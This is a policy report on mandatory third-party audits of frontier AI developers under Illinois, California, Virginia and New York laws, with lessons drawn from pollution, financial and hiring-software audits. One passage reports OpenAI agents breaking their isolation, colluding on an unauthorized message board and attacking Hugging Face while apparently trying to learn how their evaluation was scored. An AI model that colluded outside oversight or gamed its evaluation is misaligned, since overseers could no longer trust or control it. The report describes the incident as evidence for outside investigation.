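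For everyone else, the agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, and refer the matter to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine. These powers apply only to registered auditors, so a firm that never registers breaks the law but faces no specific sanction under it. The attorney general would probably have to sue under a more general statute, such as the state's unfair competition law.

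The law also protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor broke AB 1405, but not when they report something the developer did. An employee who discovers a danger at a client therefore gains no new protection.

Registration fees could be a problem for small firms. When AB 1405 was a simpler bill in 2025, the agency estimated that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the estimated cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not. The actual fees will depend on how many auditors register and whether the final version costs less to run.

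It is unclear whether an auditor must register in California to audit a San Francisco developer under Illinois law. Illinois requires largely the same controls as SB 53, so the work looks like a covered audit under AB 1405. But AB 1405 does not affect audits required by another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates", and the Illinois audit duty starts a year before the California registry must open. An auditor who works in California would be safer registering.

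### From liability shield to voluntary designation

The second California law, SB 813, covers a more select group of auditors called *independent verification organizations*. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates them for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An applicant may accept payment at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

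SB 813 sets no deadline for the first designation and does not require developers to hire a designated organization. In a later lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

That last provision is a small remnant of the original bill. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. The developer of a model they certified would have had a defense against any claim for injury or property damage the model caused, except for intentional misconduct. That defense alone could have defeated a claim by someone hurt by a carelessly built model.

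The bill would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and its safeguards against this were weak. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could have rejected or revoked a designation but not changed an applicant's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are usually on opposite sides of liability disputes, opposed the bill.

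Legislators then weakened the shield in stages. By May 2025 certification created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could have overcome that presumption with evidence of carelessness. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). As of that summer, the commission was to write two tiers of standards, one for developers that complied with the law and another for those that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers.

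Removing the legal shield made certification less dangerous but also less attractive. A developer that hires a designated organization has to pay for it and let outsiders see its failures. In return, it gets some evidence to use in a future lawsuit and perhaps a better reputation. Few developers may choose certification unless another law, an insurer or a large customer requires it.

Virginia made a similar retreat. As introduced, HB 797 would have let verification organizations apply for a license from a state technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature ordered a study instead. Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* gives the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until November 1, 2026 to report on existing standards, evaluation methods, other states' practices and the cost of a verification system. The commission must examine whether licensing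 is feasible only if it recommends such a system. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but the study does not commit them to one.

### Who could do the work

The large accounting firms are the obvious candidates. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said people broadly expected developers to be able to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. These firms routinely check whether an organization followed a written set of controls, which is most of what Illinois requires. They know much less about how to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons was rigorous.

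Evaluators such as METR have the opposite problem. They understand the models, but they mainly test what a model can do rather than certify that a company obeyed its own rules. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) adds that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would examine, and claims that Illinois forbids this. But the Act forbids a *financial* interest, so unpaid joint research would not obviously disqualify an evaluator, though a paid research contract might.

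A partnership could combine both kinds of knowledge. Because the Act accepts experience of "contracting with" experts, an accounting firm could lead the audit and hire an evaluator's staff for the technical parts. The developer would then also need to check the evaluator's finances, because the Act is unclear on whether the ban on financial interests covers an auditor's subcontractors.

In January 2026, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works to make audits of frontier developers more rigorous. It has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

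The levels on AVERI's scale would help people interpret an audit report. An auditor's finding of no problems after two weeks with documents the developer selected is much weaker evidence than the same finding after a year with direct access to the developer's systems. Illinois does not require any particular level. A yearly audit that relies mainly on the developer's own records would be nearer the bottom of the scale.

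### What outsiders have already been allowed to examine

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR, an AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records, though developers sometimes claim that such records are too sensitive for outsiders. METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on the attack the same day.

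This shows that outsiders can investigate a developer's most embarrassing failure and publish detailed findings within weeks. It is weaker evidence that a yearly audit will work, because the attack was already public, so the investigators knew what to look for, and they did not have to certify that OpenAI had complied with anything. OpenAI also decided who got access, as it could under the Illinois Act.

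In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting once a year, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Both pledges are voluntary, as is the accord on outside auditors that six technology companies signed with the White House that month. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test while there was still time to run it. But someone who spends months alongside a safety team may come to share its assumptions or help design its safeguards. California would bar an evaluator who helped design safeguards from auditing them later, while Illinois has no express rule against it.

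Anthropic had proposed a similar legal duty in June. The proposal, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions about risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about how the developer behaved during the review. Illinois requires much less, because its auditor has to judge whether the developer followed the rules, not whether the model is acceptably safe.

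Anthropic also suggested that governments publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and arrange public or pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on a single developer for money. None of the three states has adopted pooled funding.

### Whether the profession exists yet

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, made the main objection to the Illinois audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a legislative committee in May 2026 that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. In an earlier letter about AB 1405, TechNet and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

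Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already perform the audits. He said a working group of lawmakers had looked into this before keeping the requirement. Lawmakers also clarified the auditor's qualifications and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the delay gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare.

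Malackowski and Malackowski support the law but doubt that the market is ready. In their view, Illinois has described a profession that does not exist, because no body admits AI auditors, reviews their work or disciplines them. They compare the situation to the early days of electricity, when buildings were burning down and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a Chicago laboratory to test those claims independently, and it later became Underwriters Laboratories. The two founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from the profession they call for, but the Act does lack any body to admit, review or discipline auditors.

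The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Didech is probably right that a developer will be able to hire capable people. TechNet is right that there is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, so two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same developer.

The lack of a national standard matters more for some audit questions than for others. An auditor can establish whether a promised test took place before release without one, but needs judgment to decide whether senior staff had enough authority to enforce the framework, which the audit report must also assess. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the developer wrote its framework. The accounting profession's standards for this kind of work require suitable criteria, which must be objective and measurable, among other things. An accountant who followed them might refuse to certify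 compliance with a promise of "appropriate testing". A developer that wants a reputable auditor would do well to replace such phrases before 2028.

TechNet also opposed SB 813, which at the time would have created some of the standards whose absence it criticized in Illinois. It argued that separate state standards could conflict, and pointed to other verification proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. This is a reasonable argument for a national or international standard, but a weaker one for having no audits until one exists, because auditors learn what a standard should contain partly by doing audits.

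A shortage of clients may be harder to fix than a shortage of standards. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a specialist firm might depend on two or three of them for most of its income, and losing one after a critical report could ruin the firm. The large accounting firms can better afford to lose an audit, but they may earn far more from consulting for the same developer.

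## Carrying out the annual audit

Once a developer has hired an auditor, section 10(d) of the Illinois Act governs the work. The Illinois General Assembly specified when the duty starts, what the auditor may see, what the report must contain and how soon the developer must publish it, but not which months an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish.

### The calendar

A company can become a large frontier developer in two ways. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that has trained a frontier model and first takes in more than $500 million in 2027 qualifies on January 1, 2028. A company that already has the revenue qualifies when it starts to train its first frontier model, which can happen on any day of the year.

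The audit duty begins 90 days after a developer qualifies as a large developer, but never before January 1, 2028. Developers that qualify by October 3, 2027, probably including all of today's leading ones, therefore get no extra time beyond January 1. The 90-day delay applies only to the audit, so starting in 2028, a new large developer must publish and follow a framework from the day it qualifies.

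The table gives two invented examples. One company's revenue first passes the threshold in 2027. The other is an established business that starts training its first frontier model on September 1, 2028.

| Step | Qualifies January 1, 2028 | Qualifies September 1, 2028 | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2028 | September 1, 2028 | The Act |
| Audit duty starts | March 31, 2028 | November 30, 2028 | The Act |
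| Period the auditor examines | January 1 to December 31, 2028 | September 1, 2028 to August 31, 2029 | The contract |
| Auditor delivers the report | February 15, 2029 | October 15, 2029 | The contract |
| Last day to publish the report and send it to the state | March 17, 2029 | November 14, 2029 | The Act: 30 days after delivery |
| Developer hires an auditor for the next audit | March 31, 2029 | November 30, 2029 | The Act, on a cautious reading |

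From the start date, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor. A cautious developer would have a signed contract by that date, though a court might accept one signed during the following year.

A more serious problem is that the law sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The 30 days start when the developer receives it, so a developer that disliked a draft could keep asking for changes for months. If this went on long enough, the attorney general could argue that no audit had taken place, which carries a penalty. The developer and the auditor can avoid that argument by putting a delivery date in the contract.

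Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. Developers covered by SB 53 can already do this, because California has required them to have a framework since January 2026.

### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. To check on a promised biological-weapons test, an auditor could therefore ask for the test plan, the raw results and the record of the decision to release the model, rather than rely only on the transparency report's paragraph about the test.

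The Act mentions only materials and gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or use the model, so an auditor who needs either should put it in the contract. It also makes no exception for legally privileged documents, such as confidential advice from the developer's lawyers. The law firm Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege before their first audit. If a developer ran its safety decisions through its lawyers and then withheld the records, a court might have to decide whether the auditor could see them.

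The developer can also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on site and sign a confidentiality agreement, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying or removing anything. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, recommends writing these rules into the contract well in advance and notes that developers can adapt the rules they already have for outside red-teamers.

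Some limits of this kind are reasonable, since a stolen copy of a model's security plan could do real damage. But the Act also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors should document the evidence for their conclusions. An auditor who could take no notes would struggle to comply. One solution is to let the auditor write full notes and keep them in a locked room at the developer's office. The General Assembly evidently expected auditors to have notes, because it made any notes that reach the state exempt from public-records requests.

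The Act has no procedure for settling disputes over access. The auditor's best protection is the report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed. If the developer withheld the raw test results, the auditor can say so in the report or refuse to certify the audit.

### The seven parts of the report

The report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10;
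2. any material deviations from section 10, the explanation and rationale for each, and recommendations for better compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
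6. the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose a developer promised 40 tests before a release and ran 39. If the missing test repeated another, the auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance. If it was the only test of whether the model would help someone build biological weapons, the auditor should list the omission as a material deviation, whatever the overall verdict.

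An auditor assessing internal controls needs evidence that they work in practice. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, giving the board or a committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and writing down how staff should escalate serious incidents. It also recommends regular internal reviews and a set procedure for changing the framework. These arrangements are easy to document, but an organization chart cannot show whether the safety officer has any power. A record of a release the officer delayed and how the company's leaders reacted would be much better evidence.

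### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy on its website with a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It cannot redact material merely because it is embarrassing or confidential business information, although it can cite business confidentiality to limit the auditor's note-taking. In practice, the public-safety ground could cover a lot. For example, a developer that had skipped a biological-weapons test might claim that describing the gap would help an attacker, and black out most of the finding. The developer must describe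 and justify each redaction, but only as far as the underlying concern permits.

The attorney general and the agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer can make the same redactions as in the published version. Cooley's summary could give the impression that officials see everything, because it describes the developer as publishing a redacted version and providing "the audit report" to the state. Elsewhere, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the General Assembly must have expected officials to hold one sometimes. Section 10 gives neither office a right to an unredacted report, but a developer could hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek one in a lawsuit.

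Redaction matters most when the attorney general is deciding whether to sue. A redacted finding may show that something went wrong but not how badly, and the attorney general has to judge its seriousness using only the information on the developer's public website.

Two other rules limit what a developer can hide. The developer writes the published summary, but the ban on false or misleading statements about compliance applies to it. The redaction rules are part of section 10, so the next year's auditor can compare the redacted and unredacted reports and list any improper redaction as a deviation.

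The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Levi and colleagues take the quoted phrase to mean the life of the model. On a literal reading, a developer that always has some frontier model deployed could never throw a report away.

### What the auditor judges

The annual audit covers compliance with section 10 only, because the text refers to the requirements of "this Section". Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, false statements and redactions. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, and the anonymous channel for employees is in section 20, so a developer that never set up the channel could still get a clean report. Latham & Watkins, Levi and colleagues and Cooley all describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance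 with the whole Act.

One provision supports the law firms' wider reading. It lets a federal standard replace the Illinois rules only if the standard requires audits of incident reporting at least "substantially equivalent" to the Act's own. This suggests that some legislators thought the Illinois audit covered incident reports too. Section 10(d) is worded clearly enough that a court would probably follow it, but a developer can avoid the question at little extra cost by having the auditor check compliance with sections 15 and 20 as well.

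The auditor's most important job under section 10 is to check whether the developer followed its own framework, which is a *compliance audit*. In a *safety evaluation*, outsiders instead test the model or judge whether its risks are acceptable, and the EU's code of practice provides for this in some cases. A developer that fully follows a lax framework can pass its compliance audit and still release a dangerous model, while one that skips a promised test has a compliance problem even if its model is harmless.

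### Testing a vague threshold and a precise one

A typical framework promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The auditor must then determine whether the model reached that level, and the answer depends on how the developer described it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of that bill, quotes two such thresholds from documents that OpenAI and Google published with new models that year. The companies may have changed the thresholds since.

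OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk was a model able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". To check a claim that a model fell below this threshold, an auditor would need the list of biology tests, the results, the score that staff treated as meeting the threshold, and the date they chose it. The auditor can compare the results with that score if staff chose it before testing. If staff decided afterwards what counted as meaningful help, the auditor can confirm little more than that they met and recorded a reason. An expert on the audit team might disagree with the decision but be unable to call it a breach.

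Google's threshold for cyberattacks was more precise. A model reached it if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). The auditor would need estimates of what an attack costs with and without the model, and the method behind both. A drop from $2 million to $150,000 would meet the threshold, but a drop to $400,000 would not. The auditor can redo this calculation and look for signs that staff adjusted the estimates to get the answer they wanted.

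Google's numerical threshold still requires judgment, because someone must decide which attacks are high-impact, and cost estimates can vary widely. A promise to take specific steps is easier to audit than either threshold. For example, if a framework required two outside biologists to test every model at least 14 days before release, the auditor would need only their contracts, their report and the release date.

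A precise threshold can still be unsafe. A developer that used Google's wording could release a model that made major cyberattacks eight times cheaper, add no safeguards, and still comply fully. The auditor would have no duty to mention that an eightfold drop in cost might be too much.

### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

Before Illinois required audits of frontier developers, three bills in California and New York contained audit clauses, but none of those clauses became law.

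California's SB 1047 would have required a third-party auditor to assess whether a developer complied with the bill, according to the same committee's September 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). A new state board would have set auditing standards, which would have addressed industry's later complaint that Illinois auditors have none. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted records. The bill would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to judge safety. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objections concerned which models it covered, not the audits.

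The committee added a milder clause to SB 53 in July 2025, despite objections from technology companies. Audits would have started in 2030, two years later than in Illinois, to give the auditing market time to grow. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer substantially complied with its own safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, and would have had to list every part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. The state would have received only a summary, written by the auditor, who could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for misrepresenting the findings.

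The clause was gone by September. The committee's analysis lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", without identifying who raised them. The known objection was that there were too few qualified auditors, a problem the 2030 start date was meant to address.

The New York State Senate's text of an early version of the RAISE Act contains an audit clause partly identical to the Illinois one. Both clauses call for an audit of compliance with "this section", but the New York audit would have covered much more because its section required developers to implement appropriate safeguards and banned deploying unreasonably risky models. The Illinois section contains no such standard. New York lawmakers later removed the ban.

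MultiState reports that an amendment removed New York's audit clause before the final negotiations with the governor, but gives no reason. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had listed outside review of safety plans among the four things developers needed to do. He said the bill's whistleblower section was removed because existing labor law already covered most of it, but that cannot explain why the audits were dropped. The start date may have been a problem, since audits would have begun as soon as the law took effect, 90 days after enactment, but this is only a guess.

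| Bill | What the auditor would judge | What the state would see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Compliance with the bill, including its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk | Redacted records, or unredacted ones if the attorney general asked | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, July 2025 version (California) | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to check | The auditor's summary | Legislators removed the clause to address opponents' concerns |
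| RAISE Act, early version (New York) | Compliance with a section that also required appropriate safeguards | The redacted report and, on request, a copy with only the redactions that federal law required | Legislators removed the clause by amendment |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | The redacted report | Audits start in 2028 |

### Whether to start with compliance

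The best argument for starting with compliance is that an auditor can already check much of it from the developer's own records, while there may be no agreed answer on whether a model is acceptably safe. The California committee's July analysis cites public comments that evaluators lacked common standards and a mature science of measurement. Reading records for a compliance audit should also cost less than building new tests and running them on a model.

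Cooley describes AI audits as more demanding than this, since developers may have to substantiate complex judgments about model safety and prove that their safeguards work. That is true only where developers commit to it in their frameworks. An auditor must examine whether safeguards stop 99 percent of certain attacks if the developer has committed to that figure, but has much less to examine if the developer has committed only to "appropriate" safeguards.

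The main argument against compliance audits is that they can reward weak frameworks. One developer might promise twelve specific tests and run eleven, while another promises appropriate testing and runs three. The first may have to publish a report listing a material deviation, and Cooley warns that such a report could serve as a roadmap for regulators. The second may get a clean report even though it knows far less about its model, so a lawyer comparing the two would advise clients to promise less in their frameworks.

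The California committee defended audits by saying that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. The comparison is only partly right, because a developer that writes its own framework still sets the standards it is audited against. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, acknowledged this. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes her as saying that developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them.

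The committee also relied on the report by Governor Newsom's expert group, but the passages it quotes recommend outside assessment of the *risks* of models, not a check of a company's paperwork. The experts argued that thousands of people could take part, that their varied backgrounds would expose blind spots, and that they would be independent of the developer. An audit by a single firm lacks the numbers and the variety. It offers some independence, but less than the experts wanted, because they had in mind assessors without commercial ties to the developer.

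Illinois developers must publish any material change to their framework with a justification, and outsiders can compare one company's promises with another's. This may discourage a developer with a strong framework from weakening it, but it does little about a framework that was vague from the start.

Early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act each contained a simple remedy for vague promises, but Illinois adopted neither. The July version of SB 53 would have required the auditor to report unclear promises. The early RAISE Act would have required developers to write rules specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Neither remedy would have required anyone to decide how safe a model should be. An Illinois auditor can still adopt the SB 53 remedy voluntarily by using the methods part of the report to list every promise that was too vague to test.

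## What mandatory audits have achieved in other industries

Illinois will let each AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had run its pollution audits that way for over a decade when Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested whether the results were reliable. Their randomized experiment, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, is the strongest evidence on how auditors' hiring and pay affect what they report.

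### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat required a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. The auditor visited the plant several times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could close a plant that broke the limits or have its water and electricity cut off.

In some ways these rules were stricter than those in Illinois. The regulator accredited the auditors, and no auditor could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, and an auditor who reported bad readings could expect to lose the client.

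The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the industrial cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the normal system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. **Random assignment.** The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of from the plant. The fee was also higher than the usual market price, so an auditor could afford to take real measurements.
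3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again. Auditors knew that this would happen, but not where.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants in the normal system, where the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but according to the engineers' measurements, 59 percent did.

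Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Some auditors worked in both systems. They reported more truthfully on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them while still giving false readings for the plants that had hired them. Incompetence or bad equipment can't explain the difference, because the same people used the same instruments in both systems.

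The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the result. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Accuracy pay started a year later, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were really happening. A state that paid auditors from a common fund but still let developers choose them could not assume it would get the same result.

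A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than the parts of an AI audit that depend on judgment. The fall in pollution depended on plants fearing the regulator, which mainly punished extreme violations. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants responded most.

More government inspections did not have the same effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists report on a parallel experiment that roughly doubled the regulator's visits to some plants. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution hardly changed, partly because the regulator was already using its limited visits to look for the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

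### Financial audits before and after Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month Andersen removed one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

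Late that year Enron admitted overstating its past profits by more than $500 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Meanwhile, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, which ended its audit business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The fees Enron paid Andersen were less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Losing Enron would have hurt the partners who served it far more than the firm as a whole. The partner who signs an AI developer's audit may likewise feel unable to lose the client, even if a large accounting firm can afford to.

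Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, not management, must hire and supervise them. The Act bans auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design and several other services. The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. California dropped from its own registry law a broader limit on auditors joining their clients.

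The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. Its inspectors select audits, mostly those they consider risky, and examine the evidence the auditor collected. They report a serious deficiency if the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates for the six largest American firms.

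| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Big Four combined (the first four) | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The PCAOB (2026) points out in its Deloitte report that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, counts only one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms for 2025. Inspectors favor risky audits, so the deficiency rates probably overstate how often these firms fall short.

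Before this, the Big Four's combined rate had risen from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audits outside the largest firms are often worse. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 39 percent in 2024, and its inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Financial auditing has had agreed standards for decades, so AI auditors working without any will probably make at least as many mistakes.

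It is unclear how much of the latest improvement is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but has not explained this larger one. The post calls its suspicion speculative because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

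The PCAOB has punished fewer auditors. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related actions completed in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Part of the improvement is probably genuine, since the fall to 20 percent appeared in reports issued before the chair left. The drop from 20 to 8 percent is harder to interpret, because a regulator that inspects less carefully would also find fewer deficiencies.

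Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways too, but this is still better evidence that inspections work than a fall in the regulator's own count.

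Inspectors need the auditor's notes to review an audit, and the PCAOB's rules require firms to keep them for seven years. Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor from removing anything. If the state later set up an inspection program, its inspectors might find that only the developer had a complete record of an audit, or that no complete record existed.

### Which supply-chain auditors report more problems

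Large brands hire private auditors to check conditions in the factories that supply them, such as whether fire exits are open and whether the factory employs children. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits to learn which auditors reported the most violations. Auditors reported fewer when:

- the factory paid for the audit instead of the brand that bought from it;
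- a member of the team had audited the factory before;
- the team had less training or experience;
- the team was all male.

The study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and the actual number is unknown. A brand might pay for audits mainly at factories it already distrusts, so the higher violation counts in brand-paid audits could partly reflect worse factories. But the result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where the researchers controlled who paid.

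The result on returning auditors is more useful for AI, because Illinois allows the same people to audit a developer every year. Someone who has examined a framework three times will understand it better, but may also stop questioning decisions they accepted the first time. A developer could keep the same firm for its knowledge but ask it to replace part of the team each year. The result on training suggests that the Illinois competence rule should have covered the people who do the work as well as the firm.

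### New York City's audits of hiring software

The closest precedent for an AI audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce in July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use certain software to assess job candidates unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit.

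The audit's main statistic is the *impact ratio*, the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software has a low ratio can comply by publishing the figures.

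For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search for the audit results as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. Two companies could use the same product and reach different answers, depending on how much weight their managers give its scores. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered their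 survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

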